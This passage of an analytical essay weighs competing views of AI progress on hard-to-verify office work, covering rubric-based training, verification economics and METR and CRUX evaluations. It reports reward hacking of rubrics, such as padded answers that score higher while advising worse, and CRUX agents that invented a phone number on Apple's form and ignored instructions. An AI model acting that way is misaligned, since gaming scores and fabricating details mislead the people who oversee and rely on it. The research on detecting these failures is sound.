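Draft A scores 14/20, or 0.70, and Draft B scores 15/20, or 0.75. From here on, training works as it does for code. If two other drafts score 0.40 and 0.35, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The update pushes the model toward Draft B with a strength of about 1.1 and toward Draft A with a strength of about 0.8. It pushes the model away from the 0.35 draft with a strength of about 1.1 and away from the 0.40 draft with a strength of about 0.8.

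Gunjal and colleagues point out that training on verifiable rewards is a special case of this method, with a single criterion such as "the answer equals 42". On this view, scorable and unscorable tasks differ in degree, by how many criteria they have and how reliably a judge can check each one.

Their experiments were in medicine and science. They used rubrics to train a small model on about 20,000 medical questions, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained on a judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which replaced the weighted sum.

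Experts didn't have to write every rubric. In a smaller experiment, models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, and models trained on rubrics that an AI had written from a reference answer scored 35.9%. When the AI had no reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a good answer to derive the criteria from. A consulting firm has thousands of old memos that could serve as reference answers, though not all of them are good.

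In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues tested the method on tasks closer to office work. Experts wrote 1,000 practice tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria; 39% were business writing and 22% were scheduling. After training on about 900 of them, a small model met 73.4% of the criteria on tasks it hadn't seen, up from 57.9%. A model about 60 times its size met 73.9% without this training. In a separate experiment, after training in a simulated company, a larger model met every criterion on 36.8% of new tasks, up from 25.4%.

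The gains are large, but the small model's result comes from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have an interest in showing that such data works. A more basic limitation is that the score on new tasks is still a rubric score. It shows that the model got better at meeting criteria it couldn't see, which is useful, but not whether a client would prefer the result.

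An LLM judge is much cheaper than an expert. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a whole training run. The run's settings imply about 12,800 graded responses, or about a tenth of a cent each. Training produced a modest gain, from 0.756 to 0.795 on a scale of 0 to 1. At that price, memo writing has Karpathy's second property, efficiency, and the rubric at least approximates the third. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call rubrics a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers.

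Developers can also combine a rubric with ordinary checks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a model trained to write research reports. Its reward was 50% rubric score, 20% format, 20% citation quality and 10% use of search. Developers could score a slide deck the same way, using a program to check the layout and figures and a judge to check the argument. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which training on both verifiable and rubric rewards beat training on either alone.

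### When the attempts are too poor to grade

Some researchers argue that a task can look unverifiable only because AI is still bad at it. Suppose an early model writes eight memos for a bakery, and all eight misdescribe the client's business and invent a lease. An expert asked to rank them would have little basis for doing so, and might conclude that memo writing is too subjective to score. A later model writes eight memos that all get the facts right, but only three mention the deadline. The expert can now rank them easily, using the same criteria that would not have separated the earlier memos.

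This argument fits how training works, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Mehta and colleagues therefore had their experts adjust each task until leading models sometimes succeeded. Rubrics help because they give partial credit, so a draft that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets more reward than one that meets 15, even though neither is finished.

Partial credit also shows progress that a yes-or-no verdict misses. Suppose a memo has 20 criteria and, for simplicity, that a model meets each one independently with the same probability. A model that meets each criterion 80% of the time meets all 20 in about 1% of memos (0.8²⁰), while one that meets each 95% of the time meets all 20 in about 36%. A manager who checks only whether a memo is ready to send would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even though the model was improving the whole time.

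The argument explains less about tasks on which competent people disagree. GDPval's experts agreed less about the stronger models, so a memo may be easiest to score when models are mediocre. Terrible models get too little right for their drafts to be worth ranking. Once models are excellent, the remaining differences between drafts may be matters of taste or depend on how the client's business turns out.

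A poor rubric can also be the obstacle. A criterion such as "gives the new rent" would pass a memo with the wrong figure, so a useful rubric has to include the correct one. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared machine-written rubrics for financial research with rubrics written by experts. The machine-written rubrics included 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria with the right values, depending on the benchmark. This was better than earlier methods, but on the hardest of the three benchmarks, most of the experts' criteria were still missing or incomplete.

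### How models game a rubric

Draft B scored higher than Draft A even though it leaves out the deadline, and a client who relied on it could lose the shop. It missed the five points for the deadline warning but earned six for useful, less important material. Training on these scores would produce more drafts like it.

Researchers call this reward hacking: the model raises its score in ways that don't improve the work, or that make it worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

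judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise in a judge's scores is random, so it slows learning but averages out over many attempts. Bias remains, so if a judge scores longer memos slightly higher, training will make the memos longer. Reinforcement learning is powerful because it uses so many attempts, but this also makes it likely to find such flaws.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a severe case in medicine. Training a small model on rubrics raised its score on the kind of criteria it practiced on from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a set of criteria kept out of training, which physicians had written to test whether the answer made the right decision for the patient. Its answers also became four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria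 for that case, including one against burying the advice to seek care in a lot of text.

The same paper shows that the incentive to replace advice with medical vocabulary existed before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Mentioning a specific medical item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

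The damage depended on the subject. When two LLM judges compared answers without any rubric, both preferred the original model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained model in writing. This is only partly encouraging for office work, because the study had no equivalent of the physicians' criteria for writing. A client memo has something in common with both subjects, since it should read well but also contains one or two points, like the deadline, that matter far more than the rest.

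Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a better judge solves only part of the problem. They separated two causes, one of which is that the judge gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, they asked three stronger models whether the model being trained deserved credit for the criteria it had just started to get credit for. The share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

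The other cause is that the rubric leaves things out, and a stronger judge helped much less with this. A panel of leading models compared medical answers from a model trained with the stronger judge to answers from the original model. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when grading without it. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

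Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be false or padded. A rubric can therefore catch the omissions its author foresaw but may miss false statements. In checking office work, the reverse is usually true, and omissions are harder to find. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

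### Better rubrics and independent graders

Supporters of the rubric view can reply that these are faults in particular rubrics, which developers can fix. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria so that a draft gets no credit for a group unless it meets every criterion in that group. In the bakery example, the recommendation, the deadline and the rent could form one group worth 14 points, and the other three criteria a group worth 6. Draft A would still get 14/20, or 0.70, but Draft B would fall to 6/20, or 0.30. The method also adds a warning to each group about something that voids its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

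With this method, the small medical model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and slightly higher on the criteria used in training. But that is still well below the 54.1 it scored on the physicians' criteria before training. According to the paper, the original model scored well on those criteria partly because it gave cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics asked for, so some of the drop may have come from giving more complete answers.

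Yang and colleagues found that in ordinary rubric training, the training judge's score for a medical model kept climbing, to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31% and then declined. They then hid a random part of each rubric at every step so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion. This reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points when they hid about half of the criteria.

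Other researchers work on the rubrics before training starts. Mehta and colleagues had the writer of each criterion grade an answer by hand and check that the judge agreed. The writer then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation, so the writer had to define alliteration more precisely. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing the rubric defects that make gaming possible. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training the rubric writer, which gets a reward if its rubric gives a higher score to the report that people preferred.

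With any of these remedies, a developer still needs to know whether the work has improved. The best evidence on this comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, which, like strategy memos, can't be tested quickly. An AI extracted the research goals and ten criteria for each from published papers. After training, 25 experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 machine learning goals, with three experts assigned to each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and rejected it twice.

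As precautions, Goel and colleagues deducted points from plans longer than 750 words and had a stronger model, which played no part in the training, grade the plans separately. After about 120 steps, the training judge's scores kept rising but the stronger model's scores no longer rose with them, so they used the version of the trained model from step 100.

The experts still found traces of the same problem. They rated the trained model's plans as more feasible than the original model's in only 36% of comparisons, and as clearer to execute in 44%. The plans had become more thorough but also more complicated. The experts thought the trained model's plans would lead to better results, but nobody carried them out, so the experts were predicting results from a written plan, as a manager does when reading a strategy memo.

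Goel and colleagues also point out that their second precaution, using a stronger model to catch a weaker one gaming its rubric, won't work for the most advanced models. A company training the strongest model has no stronger one to use, so it would need human experts. At 45 minutes per comparison, experts could grade an occasional sample but not every attempt. Most of the gaming experiments also used small models and cheap judges. Leading developers can afford better judges, which should reduce gaming, but they also train for longer, which should increase it. There is little public evidence about which effect is larger.

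### What the two views predict

Under both views, AI will continue to improve at reconciliations and spreadsheets, and it might someday write excellent strategy memos. Better memos next year would therefore be weak evidence for either view.

The two views differ about which parts of a deliverable will improve. The verifiability view predicts that the figures and layout in the slide deck recommending a price cut will become reliable long before the recommendation does. If the rubric view is right, the recommendation should improve at a similar pace once experts have written good criteria for it.

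The two views also differ on which occupations will see the most progress. On the verifiability view, AI should keep doing better in fields with many automatic checks, such as software and accounting, than in law or management. On the rubric view, progress should be fastest where people put the most effort into writing rubrics. Law has few automatic checks, but it has many experts and clients who pay well, so AI could come to do better in law than in an easier-to-check field where nobody writes rubrics.

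The clearest test would be to train a model on rubrics for progressively longer and ask experts at each stage, without showing them the rubrics, which version's memos they would rather send. If the verifiability view is right, the experts' preference for the newer versions will level off or reverse while the rubric score keeps rising, as happened in the medical experiments. If the rubric view is right, the two will rise together as long as developers keep repairing the rubrics.

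One-off work, such as a memo about a merger unlike any the firm has handled, will have no rubric to train on. The rubric view holds for such work only if a model can apply what it learned from memos with rubrics to memos without them. An optimistic version of the verifiability view depends on the model generalizing even further, from mathematics and code to the memo.

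## The view that human checking limits how much work can be handed over

A third view is that automation is limited by how much work people can check, whatever the models can do. Even if the rubric view is right and AI learns to write client memos as well as it writes code, a firm that receives a hundred such memos a day still has to decide which to act on.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) set out this view most fully in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper about the transition to artificial general intelligence. In an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini, an economist at MIT, calls the hope that taste or judgment will stay beyond AI's reach "mostly cope", because AI keeps turning text, images and behavior into data that a machine can score. Catalini thinks AI can already do the work in many jobs, and that the difficulty is in checking the work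 and taking responsibility for it.

### Two costs and four zones

In the paper's model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The simplest version ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from 0 to 1, and gives the task at position *i* a cost of

*c_A(i)* = *i* / *K*

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. If *K* doubles, every task becomes half as expensive to automate. The cost to verify is

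*c_H(i)* = *w* × *t(i)* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t(i)* is the feedback latency, the time until the work proves right or wrong. This is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for an investment. A long wait raises the cost even if the review is short, because the checker is responsible for the outcome throughout. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some of what will happen.

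A firm automates a task if automation costs less than paying a person, and it can afford to verify the task if verification costs less than its checking budget, *B*. These two cut-offs divide work into four zones. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that a person would charge $100 per task, that the firm will spend up to $40 on checking each one, and that each day's wait to learn whether the work was correct adds $10 to the cost of verifying it.

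| Zone | Office task | Cost to automate | Wait for the truth | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial (cheap to automate, affordable to verify) | Match 40 invoices to purchase orders | $2 | 1 day | $10 |
| Runaway risk (cheap to automate, too expensive to verify) | Write a memo recommending a supplier for a three-year contract | $3 | 3 years | about $11,000 |
| Human artisan (expensive to automate, affordable to verify) | Count the furniture in an office | $600 | 1 day | $10 |
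| Pure tacit (expensive to automate, too expensive to verify) | Settle a quarrel between two team leaders | $1,000 | 6 months | about $1,800 |

An AI would need a robot or a set of cameras to count the furniture in a room, but a colleague could easily check the count by repeating it. To settle an office quarrel, an AI would need to know a history that nobody has written down, and it may take months to find out whether the settlement will last.

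The $11,000 for the memo is the cost of guaranteeing the outcome, which is a very high standard. An experienced buyer could catch a wrong price or an overlooked supplier in fifteen minutes, at a cost of perhaps $30. The model leaves out partial checks like this because it classes each task as either affordable to verify or not. Offices have to decide how much to check. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when a draft is done but not when to stop verifying one, because they don't know whether any errors remain.

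Feedback latency is also a poor measure of how much effort some office work takes to check. A summary can be checked as soon as it is written, for example, but searching a long report for anything the summary left out can still take many hours.

### The measurability gap

Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate *m_A*, and the share that people can afford to verify *m_H*. The difference is the measurability gap:

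Δ*m* = *m_A* − *m_H*

The verifiable share, *s_v*, is the share of tasks that pass both tests, which is the safe industrial zone.

Suppose an office has 100 tasks: 40 in the safe industrial zone, 20 in runaway risk, 25 in human artisan and 15 in pure tacit. AI can cheaply do 60 of them and people can afford to verify 65, so the gap is −5 percentage points. The negative gap looks reassuring even though the firm could automate 20 tasks that it couldn't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can mislead in this way, and say the risk comes from these 20 tasks, or *m_A* − *s_v*.

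Now suppose that AI becomes cheap enough to do all 100 tasks, while people can still afford to verify only 65. The gap grows to 35 points, and the number of automated tasks that are too expensive to verify rises from 20 to 35. But the share of tasks that are both automated and affordable to verify also rises, from 40% to 65%, because tasks like counting furniture become cheap enough to automate. In the model, cheaper AI expands both safe and risky automation, and the safe share shrinks only if verification becomes more expensive.

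Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to limit how much work can be handed over, partly because the best checkers may become too expensive. If an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect checkers to become less experienced.

### Why firms might use work they haven't checked

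A firm that can't afford to verify an AI's memos could keep paying a person to write them. Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will instead use the AI's memos unverified, because the savings are immediate and much of the harm comes later or falls on somebody else.

Suppose an AI's memo costs $3 and a person's costs $100, but one in a hundred of the AI's memos contains a $20,000 mistake that a person would have avoided. The firm saves $97 on each memo by using AI, but the expected harm is $200, so a firm that bore all of the harm would lose $103 per memo by switching. If the firm bears only 20% of the harm and its customers bear the rest, its expected loss is $40, and it gains $57 per memo by switching, even if nobody in the firm is careless or overconfident.

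According to Catalini and colleagues, people adopted chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code first because they could verify the results in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more of what they produce will pass the visible tests without doing what people wanted. The paper calls this output "counterfeit utility" and measures it as

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s_v*) × *L*

where *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s_v* is now the verifiable share of that work, and *τ* is how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. If *τ* is 0.9 and 65% of the work is verifiable, the loss is 0.1 × 0.35, or 3.5% of the work. More reliable agents would therefore make unchecked work less harmful. Catalini and colleagues expect *τ* to decline as the gap widens unless people put more effort into oversight, but they assume this relationship and don't derive it from how developers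 train AI.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that employees can have the same incentive as firms. In their numerical example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If doing the task takes effort worth 2.5 points, the worker's expected payoff is

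0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

Handing the task to the AI and not checking the result gives

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

so the worker delegates. The employer has more at stake in the outcome and bears less of the effort, so its payoff falls from about 6.8 to 4.9.

The outcome depends on how good the worker is at finding errors. A worker with a checking ability of 1 on the model's scale does best by delegating and then checking fairly carefully, which raises the success rate to about 80% and the employer's payoff to about 8.5. A worker whose ability is below about 0.18 does best by not checking at all. The same AI tool can therefore make one employee more valuable and another less so, even though both respond sensibly to their incentives. This result is also theoretical, and it depends on the employer judging only outcomes and not how the employee reached them.

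### Who will check the work in twenty years?

Junior staff learn to check invoices, contracts and forecasts partly by producing them. Catalini and colleagues argue that if AI takes over this work, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check its output. They call this the "missing junior loop".

In the model, experience grows with the time people spend doing tasks (*T_m*) and practicing in simulations (*T_p*), and a fraction *d* of it fades each year. It settles at

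*S\** = (*T_m* + *T_p*) / *d*

Suppose people spend 60% of their time doing tasks and 10% practicing, and experience fades by 10% a year. Experience settles at 0.7/0.1, or 7. If automation cuts the time spent doing tasks to 20%, experience eventually falls to 3. The cost to verify is inversely proportional to experience, so every check costs 7/3 as much. A check that used to cost $20 now costs about $47, which is more than the $40 budget.

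With these numbers, experience would take about 20 years to fall far enough for that check to exceed the budget. The firm would save on junior salaries right away and might not notice the shortage of checkers until much later. It could prevent the shortage by raising practice to 50% of working time, but it would have to pay for that time.

Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted people. This fits the first step of the argument, but the research measures employment, not the supply of skilled checkers, and a shortage of them would show up only later.

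Senior experts face what the paper calls the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, the correction makes the contract safer, but a developer can also use it as a training example, which helps to automate the lawyer's own job.

### What the model proves and what it assumes

Several results can be proved from the formulas. With enough computing power, every task becomes cheap to automate. The verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to verify. If people spend less time doing tasks and don't practice more, they lose experience and verification becomes more expensive.

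Catalini and colleagues' main conclusion, that checking will become the bottleneck, is largely built into their formulas. More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but doesn't affect the cost of verifying it. They also take the wage and the checking budget as given, and assume that junior work shrinks as AI improves. They allow for AI systems that check other AI systems, but assume a large penalty because both may miss the same errors.

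In the model, people also gain no experience from checking. Time spent on verification appears elsewhere but not in the equation for experience, so someone who reviewed AI-written contracts for ten years would be no better at it than on the first day. If reviewing teaches people even half as much as drafting does, the missing junior loop is a much smaller problem.

The prediction about unchecked work is less developed than the rest. Catalini and colleagues derive how much a firm would spend on verification given its liability, but they only sketch the wider market and leave the full analysis to a later version. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it can't show how many real tasks are in each zone.

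### Does twice the work need twice the human effort?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models one person who directs AI agents on a job that consists of *E* decisions. The agents can't predict what the person wants on a fraction ν of them, the novel ones, so the person has to specify those. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and divides the job into pieces. Each of these takes an amount of effort proportional to the size of the job, so total human effort is

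*H* = (ν + *c_v* + *c_c* + *c_d*) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents reduce the number in parentheses, but twice the work still takes twice the effort. Effort stops growing with the job only if all four terms fall to zero.

In this model, verifiability makes a job cheaper to supervise without changing how the effort grows. Liang illustrates this with a formula in which *v* runs from 0, for work that no machine can check, to 1, for work that a machine can check completely:

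*H* / *E* = ν(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02

If 30% of the decisions are novel, a job with 1,000 decisions takes 370 units of human effort when *v* is 0, and 80 when *v* is 1. With 2,000 decisions, both figures double, to 740 and 160. Some effort remains even with perfect checks because, as Liang points out, knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't reveal the correct one. A test can show that a budget exceeds its limit, but somebody still has to choose what to cut.

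Errors also accumulate over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the work between checks at least 80% likely to be free of mistakes, a person has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a job of 1,000 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the person has to check only about four times. The amount of checking still grows in proportion to the size of the job, but four checks per thousand steps is so little that Liang's result is compatible with handing over almost all of the work.

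Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is more an assumption of the model than a result. Simulations confirm the pattern, but they use the same assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence. According to Liang, the pattern could break if an agent learned the person's preferences during the job, because later decisions would need less input. It could also break if one high-level decision settled many smaller ones, as when choosing a template fixes the layout of 40 slides.

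The assumption that checking must grow with output is weakest for large batches of similar items. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the invoices are wrong. The same sample size works for 10,000 invoices or a million. However, the firm still won't know which of the unchecked invoices are wrong, and it can't use this method on a one-off document such as a merger memo.

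### Organizations as the bottleneck

Other researchers think the pace depends on much more than checking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Narayanan explained in an interview with O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people can change their behavior and organizations can work out new business models.

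On the institutional view, solving verification would remove one of several obstacles to handing over work. An insurer with an AI that drafts claim decisions, and a free, perfect check for each one, might still need a regulator's approval, new contracts and different jobs for its claims staff.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. They accept part of the verifiability view, but they don't treat obstacles as fixed. For example, if clinical trials slow down new medicines, they ask whether regulators could make trials faster.

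Catalini and colleagues expect AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months of February 2026. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take decades, but they also predicted that controlling AI would make up a growing part of people's jobs. Both sides therefore expect more of the remaining work to be oversight.

Invoice matching could help show which of these views is right, because it is easy to automate and verify. If checking is the main limit, firms should hand it over quickly. If organizations are the main limit, many firms will still be matching invoices by hand years after AI could do it reliably. Strategy memos, which are hard to verify, would provide another test. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt AI-written memos without adequate checks, while slow-moving institutions might delay their adoption.

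### Relying on work that nobody verifies

A critic can object that firms have always delegated work they can't verify or can't afford to verify. A small company signs the contract its lawyer drafted without repeating the legal research, and large companies pay consultants for strategies that nobody can test in advance. Firms can delegate this work because they often rely on reputation, liability and sampling instead of verification.

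A lawyer who makes bad mistakes loses clients, so a long record of satisfied clients is some evidence that the lawyer's next contract will be sound. An AI model can build a record much faster, because thousands of firms may use it in the same month. But that record is weaker evidence once the developer releases a new version, and a flaw in the model can affect all its users at once.

Liability can protect a client who can't judge the work. If the AI's supplier must pay for a missed deadline, it has a reason to find out how often that happens and to charge accordingly. In their own account, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell insured outcomes, and they say that legal liability and reputational penalties would lead firms to spend more on verification. They also consider sampling inevitable, because experts can't review everything. They disagree with the critic mostly about whether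 these arrangements will grow as fast as the amount of AI work.

All three arrangements depend on somebody eventually discovering failures. Failures in contract work, such as a missed deadline or an unenforceable clause, tend to come to light, but a bad strategy memo may never be exposed. Consultants then earn good reputations by being persuasive or lucky, and a court would struggle to decide whether their advice was negligent. Firms have had this problem for as long as they have bought advice, but AI could make it much more common by making memos cheaper to produce.

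The critic can also question the assumption that checking stays expensive. Cowen (2026) reports in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* that *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine reviewed 100 papers accepted by five top economics journals. Several AI models did most of the checking, and a human reviewer looked for serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues and found at least one grave error in one paper in ten. AI thus helped to show that even expert-reviewed work had been checked less thoroughly than readers might suppose.

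That is about 42 issues per paper, though, and somebody has to decide which matter. Cowen also quotes an experiment on theoretical papers by the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the human judgment that finds it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI would then lower the cost to verify more for specific questions than for open-ended searches. An office manager could easily ask an AI whether a supplier's quotation expires before Friday, but would first have to think to check the date.

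## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

AI agents are improving quickly at both checkable and open-ended work, but are still noticeably worse at open-ended work. A task is open-ended if nobody can fully specify in advance what counts as success, as with choosing a research question or deciding whether to cut prices. The verifiability view predicts this gap, but the rubric view can also explain it if developers have so far put less effort into rubrics than into automatic tests. The two views differ on whether the gap will last, so it matters whether it is growing, but the data on that are poor.

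### METR's time horizons

The evaluator METR measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. The hours are human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

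METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

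The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

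The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much less between three minutes and 30 than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

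For office work, the main limitation is the choice of tasks. A programming task with a checkable answer and a strategy memo can both take 27 hours but may have little else in common.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR also tested models on tasks that are harder to score and reported progress on these too, but found that the models' judgment was weaker where feedback is slow or unclear.

One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. A good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters and be hard for a model to pass without that ability. A program can confirm that an evaluation runs, but not that its results would be worth knowing. Planning an audit requires similar judgment.

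Another task was to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the models fell short of human performance on it. An argument can be clear and consistent but start from an implausible assumption, so grading it takes more than looking for errors of logic. Reviewing a slide deck's recommendation has the same difficulty.

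These results fit the verifiability view, but they don't show why the models did worse. Developers may have put less effort into philosophy than into code, as Karpathy's point about training choices suggests.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. But it also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code and a program scores the results. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused on training models to work without external tools, as the test requires. It had only about a year of early WeirdML data for comparison, so it could also have missed a change. If the training explanation is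 right, automatic scoring isn't enough for rapid progress, and developers also have to train models for that kind of task.

### CRUX and the case for open-world evaluations

Some researchers think benchmarks are the wrong tool for measuring open-ended work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. A high score may then overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA.

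Kapoor and colleagues propose testing agents on a few long, messy, real tasks, letting people help with incidental obstacles, and reading the record of what the agent did. They call these open-world evaluations and run them through a project named CRUX. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This involved signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and waiting for approval.

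The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The project cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. This wasn't apparent from Apple's approval, and the researchers found it by reading the agent's logs.

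One success shows that an agent can do a task but not how often it would succeed. The experiment also had a clear end point, because Apple either accepts an app or doesn't. The result suggests that agents can handle some of the messiness of real work, but it is weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

### When agents tried to do research

A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on work with no such end point. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with spreadsheet-like tables has changed in character.

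Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed each paper as they would a conference submission, scoring it from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with logistics, such as fixing a bug in the software that ran the agents, extending the deadline and asking for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Eleven answered, and nine of them expected that to happen.

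The agents did much worse at deciding what to investigate and when to change course. Their first ideas resembled the authors' ideas, but they rejected the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Automated reviewers found many of the faults the authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

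An office equivalent would be an analyst who builds a spreadsheet that answers the wrong question, is told so, and adds a footnote instead of redoing the analysis. Each formula passes its test, but the analyst chose the wrong thing to calculate.

But some of the failures involved requirements that are easy to check. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them. A program could check the length in a second. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. An agent can therefore fail at an easily verified task if nothing makes it run the check or act on the result.

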